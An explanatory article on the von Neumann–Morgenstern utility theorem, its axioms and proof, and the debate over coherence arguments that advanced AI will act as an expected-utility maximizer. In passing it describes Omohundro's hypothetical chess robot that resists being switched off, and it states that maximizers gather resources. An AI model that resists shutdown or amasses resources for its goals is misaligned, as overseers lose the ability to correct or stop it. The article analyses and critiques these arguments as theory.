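# The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and coherence arguments about advanced AI

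## The theorem, its four axioms and what it assumes

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, one can assign a number to each possible outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. Decision theorists call these numbers utilities and their weighted average the gamble's expected utility. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, published the result in the 1940s as groundwork for game theory, and economists still use it as their standard model of choice under risk.

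Writers on LessWrong, an online forum, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, later combined the theorem with the claim that others can exploit any agent that violates its axioms. They concluded that advanced AI systems will look like maximizers of expected utility. Whether this follows depends a good deal on exactly what the theorem proves, which is less than many people assume.

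### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theorem starts with a finite set of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A lottery assigns each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A certain outcome is also a lottery, with probability one on that outcome. Given two lotteries p and q and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery of playing p with probability α and q otherwise. Only the final probabilities matter, so a coin flip whose prize is another coin flip is the same lottery as a single draw with the probabilities multiplied out. If an agent enjoys the suspense of a second round, its preferences can't reflect this unless the suspense is included in the description of the outcomes.

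The theorem models an agent's preferences as a relation, ≽, where p ≽ q means that the agent ranks p at least as high as q. Strict preference, p ≻ q, means that p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not. Indifference, p ∼ q, means that both hold. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) illustrates the theorem with three holiday destinations: Paris, Rome and a remote village. This section uses the same example for the axioms.

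*Completeness* requires that for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both. The agent must therefore prefer one option or be indifferent between them. Someone who doesn't prefer a trip to Paris or a trip to Rome, but doesn't regard them as equally good, violates the axiom. Adding a small bonus to the Rome trip can distinguish this from indifference. An indifferent person would then prefer Rome, but someone who cannot compare the two trips may still have no preference.

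*Transitivity* requires that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. An agent that prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to the village and the village to Paris violates it. Completeness and transitivity together put all lotteries into a single ranking, with ties allowed.

*Continuity* applies to three lotteries in strict order, p ≻ q ≻ r. There must then be probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r. In words, nothing is so bad that every chance of it, however tiny, ruins a gamble, and nothing is so good that every chance of it, however tiny, redeems one. A person who prefers a dollar to nothing, but would turn down the dollar at any risk of death whatever, violates continuity. (Most people who describe themselves this way will still cross a road to save a dollar.)

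*Independence* requires that, for any p, q and r, and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change their order. An agent that prefers Paris to Rome, yet prefers a coin flip between Rome and the village to a coin flip between Paris and the village, violates it. The rationale is that the branches of a lottery exclude one another. The value of a good in a bundle depends on what else is in it, as a left shoe is worth more to someone who also owns the right one, but nobody who plays a lottery between Paris and the village ends up with both. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker's 1995 history of the axiom, gives the shoe example and notes that critics of expected utility tend to attack independence first.

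### The theorem and its proof

A preference relation over the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a real number u(x) to each outcome x, such that for all lotteries p and q:

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x)

The proof that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms is short. The order on the real numbers is complete and transitive, so any ranking by a number is too. The expected utility of αp + (1 − α)r is α times that of p plus (1 − α) times that of r. Comparing this with the same mixture of q and r cancels the r terms, which gives independence. As α decreases from 1 to 0, the expected utility of the mixture changes continuously from that of p to that of r, which gives continuity.

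Deriving utilities from the axioms takes more work, and the proof does it by constructing u. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that among finitely many outcomes there is a best one, b, and a worst one, w. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between everything, and any constant function represents its preferences. Otherwise, independence implies that between any two lotteries that yield b with some probability and w the rest of the time, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of b.

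For any outcome x ranked strictly between b and w, x is better than a mixture of b and w when the chance of b is near 0 and worse when it is near 1, so there is a threshold where the order changes. At the threshold, the mixture cannot be strictly better than x, because by continuity a slightly smaller chance of b would still beat x, and the threshold would be lower. The same argument in reverse shows that it cannot be strictly worse. By completeness, the agent must therefore be indifferent between the two. The utility of x is the probability of b at this threshold, and the same rule gives b utility 1 and w utility 0.

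The last step is to replace each outcome x in any lottery with the mixture of b and w that the agent ranks equal to x. By independence, these replacements don't change the lottery's place in the ranking. The result is a lottery over just b and w, in which the probability of b is Σ p(x)u(x), the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of b, it ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

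In Li's example Paris is best, the village worst, and the agent is indifferent between Rome for certain and a 70% chance of Paris with a 30% chance of the village. So the utilities are 1, 0.7 and 0. Consider two lotteries:

| | Paris | Rome | Village | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 |

This agent values A as much as a 64% chance of Paris and B as much as a 66% chance, with the village as the outcome otherwise, so it prefers B. An agent that ranks the destinations in the same order but assigns Rome a utility below two thirds would prefer A.

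The choice of 1 and 0 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, Paris, Rome and the village get 30, 27 and 20. A now scores 26.4 and B 26.6, and no comparison between any two lotteries changes. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in their zero point and the size of a degree. But once someone has picked numbers for the best and worst outcomes, the rest are fixed. Rome must be 70% of the way up from the village to Paris, because the agent is indifferent between Rome and a lottery with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the destinations in order but puts A ahead of B. Because the scale is arbitrary, adding up the utilities of two different agents, or asking which of them wants Paris more, makes no sense without a further convention for matching their scales.

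### From the 1944 book to the textbook version

In the first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed utility largely in words and promised to publish the proof in a journal. They published it instead as an appendix to the second edition, in 1947. The appendix does not contain the four axioms in their present form. Independence in particular is missing, and Fishburn and Wakker found no explicit statement of it even in the third edition of 1953.

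The mathematics was still correct. What von Neumann and Morgenstern called a utility was in effect a class of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent, and they defined mixing on these classes instead of on single lotteries. This works only if the result of mixing does not depend on which member of a class one picks, which is already a form of independence. Fishburn and Wakker compare it with adding masses, which presupposes that one can swap an object for another of equal mass without changing the total. Experiments have established this for masses, but whether it holds for preferences is the question in dispute, and the notation obscured this assumption. Norman Dalkey noticed the problem in 1949, with little effect. Jacob Marschak and John Nash each published the independence axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952.

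In 1950 the statistician Leonard Savage persuaded the economist Paul Samuelson to accept the axiom, at first with a book-making argument, which shows that a bettor who violates the axiom will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Samuelson soon found the argument from mutually exclusive branches more convincing. The book-making argument closely resembles the money pumps (series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off) on which the later case about AI rests.

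The theorem has since been formalized at least twice in proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalized both directions, and Li (2025) formalized the existence and uniqueness of the utility function in the language Lean. Li's continuity axiom starts from p ≽ q ≽ r with p ≻ r. This premise allows q = p, and in that case the axiom requires a mixture of p and r that is strictly preferred to p, which independence rules out. Read literally, Li's axioms therefore hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. Lean doesn't detect this kind of problem, because it checks whether a conclusion follows from the axioms, not whether the axioms are the intended ones. Using the strict premise p ≻ q ≻ r instead fixes the problem.

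### What "VNM-rational" leaves open

An agent is VNM-rational if its preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms. LessWrong's wiki entry *VNM theorem* summarizes the result as "rational decision making is best-average-case decision making", which is fair only if "rational" means satisfying the four axioms and nothing more.

A VNM-rational agent maximizes average utility, not the average of money or anything else one could measure before knowing its preferences. Someone who takes $1,000 for certain over a 20% chance of $10,000 gives up $1,000 on average, but can still be VNM-rational if the utility of $1,000 is more than a fifth of the way from the utility of nothing to that of $10,000. The axioms also don't restrict which outcomes an agent ranks high. An agent that gives away all it owns can satisfy them, and so can one that cares only for itself, or one that wants above all to spend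 its holidays in a remote village.

The theorem also doesn't describe how an agent makes its choices. It is a representation theorem, which means it proves that any preferences satisfying the axioms can be described by a formula, in this case expected utility, whatever process produces them. A lookup table whose entries satisfied the axioms would be VNM-rational even if it never calculated an expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking expectations is legitimate. In the theorem, the preferences come first and the utilities summarize them, so saying that an agent chose B over A *because* B has the higher expected utility gets the order backwards.

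### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem assumes three things before any axiom applies. The first is a list of outcomes. The proof works for any list, so whoever applies the theorem must decide whether an outcome is the state of the world at some moment or a whole history that includes the agent's own actions. Much of the dispute about AI depends on this choice. The second is the probabilities, which are given as part of each lottery. The third is unlimited computation, because the agent has to rank infinitely many lotteries consistently without using any time or effort.

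Savage's theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), does not take probabilities as given. Savage starts with a set of states of the world, one of which is true, and a set of consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and the agent has preferences between acts. The central axiom is the sure-thing principle, which is similar to the independence axiom. Fishburn and Wakker retell Savage's illustration, in which a businessman would want to buy a property if the Republican wins the next election, and also if the Democrat wins. The businessman should then buy it without waiting for the result. Other axioms allow beliefs to be inferred from bets. An agent that would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads treats rain as more likely, provided the choice stays the same when the prize changes. From all the axioms together, Savage derived a unique probability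 for each event and a utility function, unique up to scale and zero point, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. These probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs, but the theorem still assumes that the agent has a complete list of states and consequences and that computation takes no time or effort.

In *Embedded Agency*, MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019) question these remaining assumptions by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He stands outside it, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than it, made of the same stuff, and able to alter herself. Their main example of a theory made for Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment. They do not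 single out the VNM theorem, but they argue that the best current theories of rational agency make the same assumptions. The fixed list and computation that uses no resources are clear examples.

An agent that is part of the world can run into trouble even when choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it knows its own program, it may be able to work out that it will take the ten. The probability of its taking the five is then zero, so calculating the expected utility *given* that it takes the five requires dividing by zero. Agents that reason by logical proof can do worse. Suppose a program looks for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five yields more, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If this sentence had a proof, the program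 would find it and take the five. The sentence would then be true, because the part about taking the ten would have a false premise, and in logic a false premise implies anything. So a proof of the sentence would guarantee its truth. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any sentence for which this can be proved is itself provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five.

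An agent smaller than its world cannot store one complete and accurate description of it, let alone a list of all the candidate descriptions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the true description is not on the agent's list, the usual guarantees for learning from evidence no longer hold, and the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever. Ordinary probability theory also gives every logical truth probability 1, including those that no physical computer could ever work out.

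None of this affects the proof of the VNM theorem. Demski and Garrabrant partly accept the defence that every theory idealizes and that a real agent might come close enough, since they think AIXI sheds light on whatever in a real agent approximates ideal learning. But they argue that an embedded agent also faces other kinds of problems, which a better approximation would not solve. The clearest example is a change in the agent itself. An agent may discover that it framed its goals in terms that do not match how the world works, or that there are outcomes it had never thought of, and it then has to rank things it had not ranked before. The four axioms apply to both the old ranking and the new one, but they do not constrain how the agent gets from one to the other.

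## The coherence argument, and the case for transitivity and independence

The VNM theorem describes agents whose preferences satisfy the four axioms. It gives no reason to expect that an AI system's preferences will satisfy them. The coherence argument is an attempt to supply that reason, and it has four steps:

1. An agent that violates one of the axioms will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy, meaning a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
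2. Advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies, or at least not in ways that humans can see.
3. So advanced agents will look to us like expected-utility maximizers.
4. Such maximizers pursue goals, and gather resources to pursue them with.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps and the theorem if step 1 holds for every axiom. Step 4 adds a claim about what these agents would want.

### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

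Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build self-improving AI, put the argument together in 2007. Von Neumann, Savage and their successors had started from a list of axioms that a rational agent supposedly accepts. Omohundro (2007) conceded in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey any such list, but it is easier to argue that the system will be worse off if it doesn't. So he recast the axioms as the absence of "vulnerabilities", which are ways of using up resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and waste time and fuel.

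Evolution removes vulnerabilities only in situations that animals actually meet. Omohundro described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, presumably because its ancestors had never lived among shiny bumpers. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses before anyone had found them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) added that the system has this incentive only if the repairs don't take too many resources. He then went straight to step 4, with the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off because it can't win games while off.

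In the same lecture, Omohundro described the expected utility theorem as showing that any agent must behave like an expected-utility maximizer or be open to exploitation. The theorem doesn't show this, since exploitation appears in neither its axioms nor its conclusion. Step 1 therefore needs a separate argument for each axiom.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out some of these arguments for a general audience in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), published on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Some of his examples don't require an exploiter. In one, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants only to save lives. If the administrator spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, but leaves out $10,000 of hygiene training that would save a hundred people, the same money could have saved more lives. More generally,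 if no single price per life is consistent with the administrator's choices, rearranging the budget could save more lives, at least where each option is small compared with the whole budget.

The argument is still in use. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, presents the VNM theorem as the classical "coherence theorem" and gives two reasons to expect agents to maximize expected utility. The first is that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle and end up poorer, so competition may select for agents that behave like maximizers. This reason supports only transitivity, one of the theorem's four axioms. The second reason, which does not depend on the axioms, is that developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores actions with a numerical reward. But Levine adds that a trained agent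 often does not adopt the reward as its own objective.

### Transitivity

Yudkowsky's example is a person who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before the slice arrives, someone offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom, both at no charge. The person accepts both swaps and ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. The penny can stand for anything the person would rather not lose, including the time it takes to pass slices around. The example doesn't show which topping to prefer, since any consistent ranking avoids the loss.

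These trades work only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Losing to an opponent who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality, as Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*, so in a fair test, the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. It can then reason backwards. It would take mushroom over onion at the last offer, so accepting onion means ending up with mushroom. It therefore stops at pineapple, which it thinks is worth a penny more than mushroom, and is no worse off by its own preferences.

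Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers. The agent holds a slice of mushroom pizza, and the exploiter first offers to leave and make no more offers in return for a penny. If the agent refuses, it will be offered a swap for onion, and if it refuses that too, a swap for pineapple. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers pineapple to mushroom. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to pineapple, and since the agent prefers onion to pineapple, it would accept the onion. This makes the first offer a choice between onion and mushroom less a penny. The agent prefers the mushroom, so it pays, even though it knew from the start that it could keep its slice for free by refusing all three offers.

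For cycles of strict preference, this argument is about as strong as such arguments get. The full transitivity axiom also covers indifference, and for that part Gustafsson needs completeness as a premise. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss. Strictly speaking, then, step 1 fails for continuity.

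### Independence and the Allais gambles

The best-known evidence against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published a pair of choices in 1953 on which most people's answers violate the axiom. Yudkowsky uses a simplified version:

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1M for certain | 90% chance of $5M |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1M | 45% chance of $5M |

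Losing any of these gambles yields nothing. Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. The second pair is the first pair with a 50% chance of nothing mixed into both gambles, so independence requires the same choice both times.

No utility function fits the usual answers. Since the zero point is arbitrary, let u($0) = 0. Preferring A in the first choice means u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M). Preferring B in the second means 0.45 × u($5M) > 0.5 × u($1M), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first inequality. An expected-utility maximizer chooses B both times if the extra $4 million is worth more than a ninth as much as the first million, and A both times if it is worth less.

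Yudkowsky shows how the inconsistency can lose money by imagining a switch with two positions, A and B, which starts at A. In a minute he will flip a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets whichever gamble from the first choice the switch selects. Before the flip, A therefore amounts to a 50% chance of $1M and B to a 45% chance of $5M, and the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A now means a certain $1M, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back and has spent two pennies to leave it where it started. If the coin lands heads, the player has lost one penny. Leaving the switch alone would have been better either way. Yudkowsky offers this only as a glimpse of the real argument, which he takes to be Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

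A player with foresight would anticipate the second payment and never make the first. Gustafsson describes a money pump that works on this player too. The switch starts at B, and before the flip the player can pay a penny to lock it there. The player knows that they would move an unlocked switch to A after tails, so refusing the lock amounts to taking a 50% chance of $1M. They prefer a 45% chance of $5M, less a penny, so they pay for the lock, even though they could have left the switch at B for free.

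Dutch book arguments apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

One defence of the usual choices is that winning nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than winning nothing after a long shot. If so, these are two different outcomes and the choices violate no axiom. Yudkowsky accepts that such feelings matter, but doubts that a minute's comfort is worth a likely $5 million. One can also remove the feelings from the example by sending the prize to a charity and never telling the chooser the result. If someone still wants the certain million in the first choice and the long shot in the second, disappointment can't explain it.

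### Keeping to a plan

A player who makes a plan and sticks to it loses no pennies to either version of the switch. Suppose the plan is to play B. The player declines the lock when the switch starts at B, and leaves the switch alone when the coin lands tails. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen developed the idea at length in 1990.

Peter Hammond published a proof in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what can still happen. The switch penalizes agents that fail to carry out their plans. A resolute agent carries out its plans but violates the second condition, because after tails it still considers that the coin might have landed heads.

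Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. After tails, the player by assumption prefers the certain million. Any reasons for the plan no longer apply, and having adopted it is not itself a reason to follow it. The player might reply that it has made deviation impossible, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. But that adds an option to the original problem, and an exploiter can charge for that option.

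This is a serious objection to resolute choice as a theory of rationality. It supports the coherence argument much less, because step 1 is about losses, and the resolute player has lost nothing. Once Omohundro's self-improving system notices that it is wasting pennies, it could stop by adopting independence or by learning to keep its plans, and the money pump gives it no reason to prefer independence.

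### Ranking gambles without independence

A resolute agent still needs some way to decide which plan is best. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule that permits the Allais choices. Where expected utility multiplies the utility of a prize by its probability p, Buchak's risk-weighted rule multiplies it by r(p), where r rises from 0 to 1 as p does and its shape expresses the agent's attitude to risk. (For gambles with several prizes, the rule starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each step up from there, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.) Let u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 1.2, and let r(p) = (p + p⁴)/2. The values are then:

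| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | r(1) × 1 = 1 | r(0.9) × 1.2 = 0.934 |
| Second choice | r(0.5) × 1 = 0.281 | r(0.45) × 1.2 = 0.295 |

This agent makes the usual choices. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would take B both times, because B's expected utility is 1.08 against 1 in the first choice and 0.54 against 0.5 in the second. Whether the agent switches depends on the shape of r. With r(p) = p², B's weight would be 81% of A's in both choices, so the agent would choose the same way both times.

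Because the rule gives every lottery a number, it satisfies completeness and transitivity, and with a continuous r it satisfies continuity too. The only axiom it violates is independence. The rule also doesn't recommend anything silly in a single choice. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts stochastic dominance, which forbids preferring one gamble to another if the other offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some. A Buchak agent will still pay for the lock if it decides afresh at each step. It won't pay if it ranks whole plans by the rule and keeps to the best one, even though it still isn't an expected-utility maximizer.

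Scott Garrabrant rejects independence for another reason, fairness. His example in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022) is a married couple, treated as one agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They plan to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he most wants. So they prefer Boston to Atlanta, but prefer "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" to "California if possible, otherwise Boston".

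Garrabrant's rule takes the geometric mean of the spouses' expected utilities, which for two people with equal weight gives the same ranking as multiplying them. Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California have utilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 for Alice, and 0.2, 0.4 and 1 for Bob. Boston then ranks above Atlanta, with a product of 0.20 against 0.16. When both plans include the 80% chance of California, the Atlanta plan gives Alice 0.56 and Bob 0.84, for a product of 0.47. The Boston plan gives them 0.50 and 0.88, for a product of 0.44, so the Atlanta plan now ranks higher.

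Suppose the job falls through and someone offers them Boston for a penny. They decline. Garrabrant calls such an agent updateless, because after learning that California is out, it still gives weight to the case where California was available. He goes further than resolute choice. Even if the couple had never discussed Atlanta and Boston until the offer fell through, they could ask which plan they would have made and follow it. This partly escapes Gustafsson's complaint about old plans, since the couple follow the plan for its merit and not because they adopted it, but they are still weighing a branch that can no longer happen.

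The obvious reply is that the couple care about fairness, so the description of the outcomes should include it. Gustafsson says this about a similar case, in which a mother with one treat and two children would rather flip a coin than choose between them. He argues that a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from a child getting it unfairly. Likewise, "Atlanta, after Bob had a good chance of California" could be a separate outcome, and the couple might then satisfy independence. This reply is reasonable in the mother's case, but if we could redescribe outcomes without limit, any choices could be made to satisfy independence, and we could not use it to predict the behavior of an AI or anyone else.

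*On the Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post of 8 March 2026, combines these arguments and recommends giving up expected utility theory altogether. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers tried for centuries to prove before finding that consistent geometries could do without it. Its central claim, that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding money pumps, is correct. The post at first said that agents with foresight alone could also avoid them without independence. This was qualified after the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected, and the example of the lock on the switch shows why the qualification was needed.

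The post's main positive example, from ergodicity economics, is weaker. In this programme, associated with the physicist Ole Peters, an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. When gains and losses compound, this is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of final wealth. The agent is therefore maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, which satisfies independence. Like any expected-utility maximizer, it bets differently when the rules of the game change.

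The post also defends the choices in Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. This counts against Savage's axioms, which are supposed to yield the agent's probabilities, and in particular against the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow. The probabilities in VNM lotteries are given, so the paradox doesn't apply to them directly.

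According to the post, uncertainty about a probability p lowers the average growth rate of a gambler who stakes a fixed fraction f of their wealth. But the growth rate it uses, p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f), is linear in p, so uncertainty that leaves the mean of p unchanged has no effect on the average growth rate. Only the post's case for agents that keep to their plans remains valid.

### Will advanced agents avoid dominated strategies?

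Even if step 1 held for every axiom, step 2 would still need support. Yudkowsky himself says that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, because considering every possibility would take too much computation. He argues that if a powerful machine intelligence is going in circles because the circle is too hard for it to detect, humans won't detect it either, so its preferences will look consistent to them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a companion entry, makes the claim conditional: if whatever process made the AI so capable has also removed the self-defeating behavior that humans can see, then the AI will probably look coherent to them.

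Step 2 is easier to believe when it is limited to visible behavior, but some violations are easy to see. Allais's two questions are enough to reveal a violation of independence. An AI that was averse to risk in Buchak's way, and kept to its plans, might answer them as most people do. It would lose nothing by this, so there would be no flaw to correct.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's forecast, points out that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer, and that real agents can be only approximately rational, as Omohundro had acknowledged. Any pressure towards maximizing expected utility must come from how people build AI systems and what happens to those systems afterwards.

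The philosopher Adam Bales examines that pressure in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, the market will favor the competent ones, and AI systems will help to improve their successors. Bales accepts that this should reduce exploitability if being exploitable makes a system less competent, but he doubts that it will eliminate exploitability. Company boards face fierce competition, and many still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If one director ranks three options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Presumably it is hard to pump money out of a board this way, or voting has advantages that make up for the losses.

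Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems. An agent loses money to a money pump only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI can also use lies, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. Making its preferences consistent also takes effort that an agent could spend on, say, understanding financial markets, and the computation needed to maximize expected utility exactly soon becomes unmanageable as the agent describes the world in more detail.

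Another problem applies directly to Omohundro's self-improving system. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, for example, it will use resources to get A instead of C, even though the first AI prefers C. So an AI with cyclic preferences has a reason not to repair them.

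Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that advanced AI systems will tend to come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would have, mostly in situations that they meet often or in which someone is likely to exploit them.

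## Incomplete preferences, and whether any theorem supports the argument

The coherence argument also needs completeness, which Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume rather than establish. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used this gap to attack step 1. Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none proves this.

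### What the cited theorems prove

Dominated strategies don't appear in the VNM theorem or Savage's theorem. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. A bettor can set consistent prices for bets on rain and still be unable to rank Paris and Rome.

The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument, comes closest. For example, a doctor might have to choose a treatment after seeing a test result. A policy assigns a treatment to each possible result, and its average payoff depends on whether the patient is ill. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well for both ill and healthy patients, and better for at least one group. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its average payoff for ill patients on one axis and for healthy patients on the other. If the doctor can also randomize between policies, the undominated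 ones lie along the outer edge of the shape these points form, and a straight line can be drawn through each of them with no policy beyond it. The slope of that line gives probabilities of illness and health under which the policy has the highest expected payoff.

So the theorem does get from "not dominated" to "maximizes expected utility", and it derives the probabilities along the way. But plotting the points requires a numerical payoff for every outcome, and numbers are completely and transitively ordered. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and it implies nothing about an agent whose preferences are not.

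John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had argued earlier that critics of the coherence argument are wrong to focus on the VNM theorem. Yudkowsky's essay never mentions it, and Wentworth thinks the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem matter more because they derive probabilities instead of assuming them. This is a good answer to critics who object that VNM takes probabilities as given, but it doesn't help with completeness, which Savage takes as an axiom. Wentworth also concedes that his case rests on many partial results that point in a similar direction, and he suspects that the "real" coherence theorem has yet to be discovered.

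Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also criticizes coherence arguments, thought Thornley's slogan went too far and replied with a small coherence theorem. It concerns an agent that, for any two possible worlds, will name the sum it would pay to move from one to the other. The theorem assumes that the agent would not pay for every move in a series that leads back to its starting point. It follows that if the agent would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it won't pay to move from Z to X. Otherwise it would pay for every move in a series that starts and ends at X.

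Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles of strict preference, which is a much weaker requirement than expected-utility maximization. Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems under Thornley's definition, though he found the definition odd and said he and others had already questioned completeness. They ended up agreeing on the weaker statement that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer if it has complete preferences and never pursues a dominated strategy.

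The agreed statement holds only for one decision problem at a time, and the probabilities needn't match known odds. The agent who ranks whole plans by Buchak's rule has complete preferences and loses no pennies, yet makes the Allais choices. The complete class theorem supplies probabilities for each choice separately. With a utility of 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, taking the certain million makes sense only if the $5 million gamble fails at least one time in six, but the agent knows that it fails one time in ten. The second choice makes sense only if the gamble fails at most one time in six.

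### Dominated acts under Savage's axioms

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a LessWrong post of 21 April 2026, argues that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between one act and another that is better in every state.

Suppose the states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage's axioms imply that any event of positive probability can be divided into less probable parts. A single state can't be divided, so each state has probability zero, although together they have probability 1. (Standard probability theory forbids this, because it requires a countable list of zero-probability states to have total probability zero.) One act pays $1 in every state, and a second pays $1 plus 1/n dollars in state n. The second always pays more. But for any N, however large, the states below N have a total probability of zero, and in all the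 others the second act pays at most 1/N dollars more. If utility changes smoothly with money, the gain in expected utility is smaller than any positive number, so it is zero.

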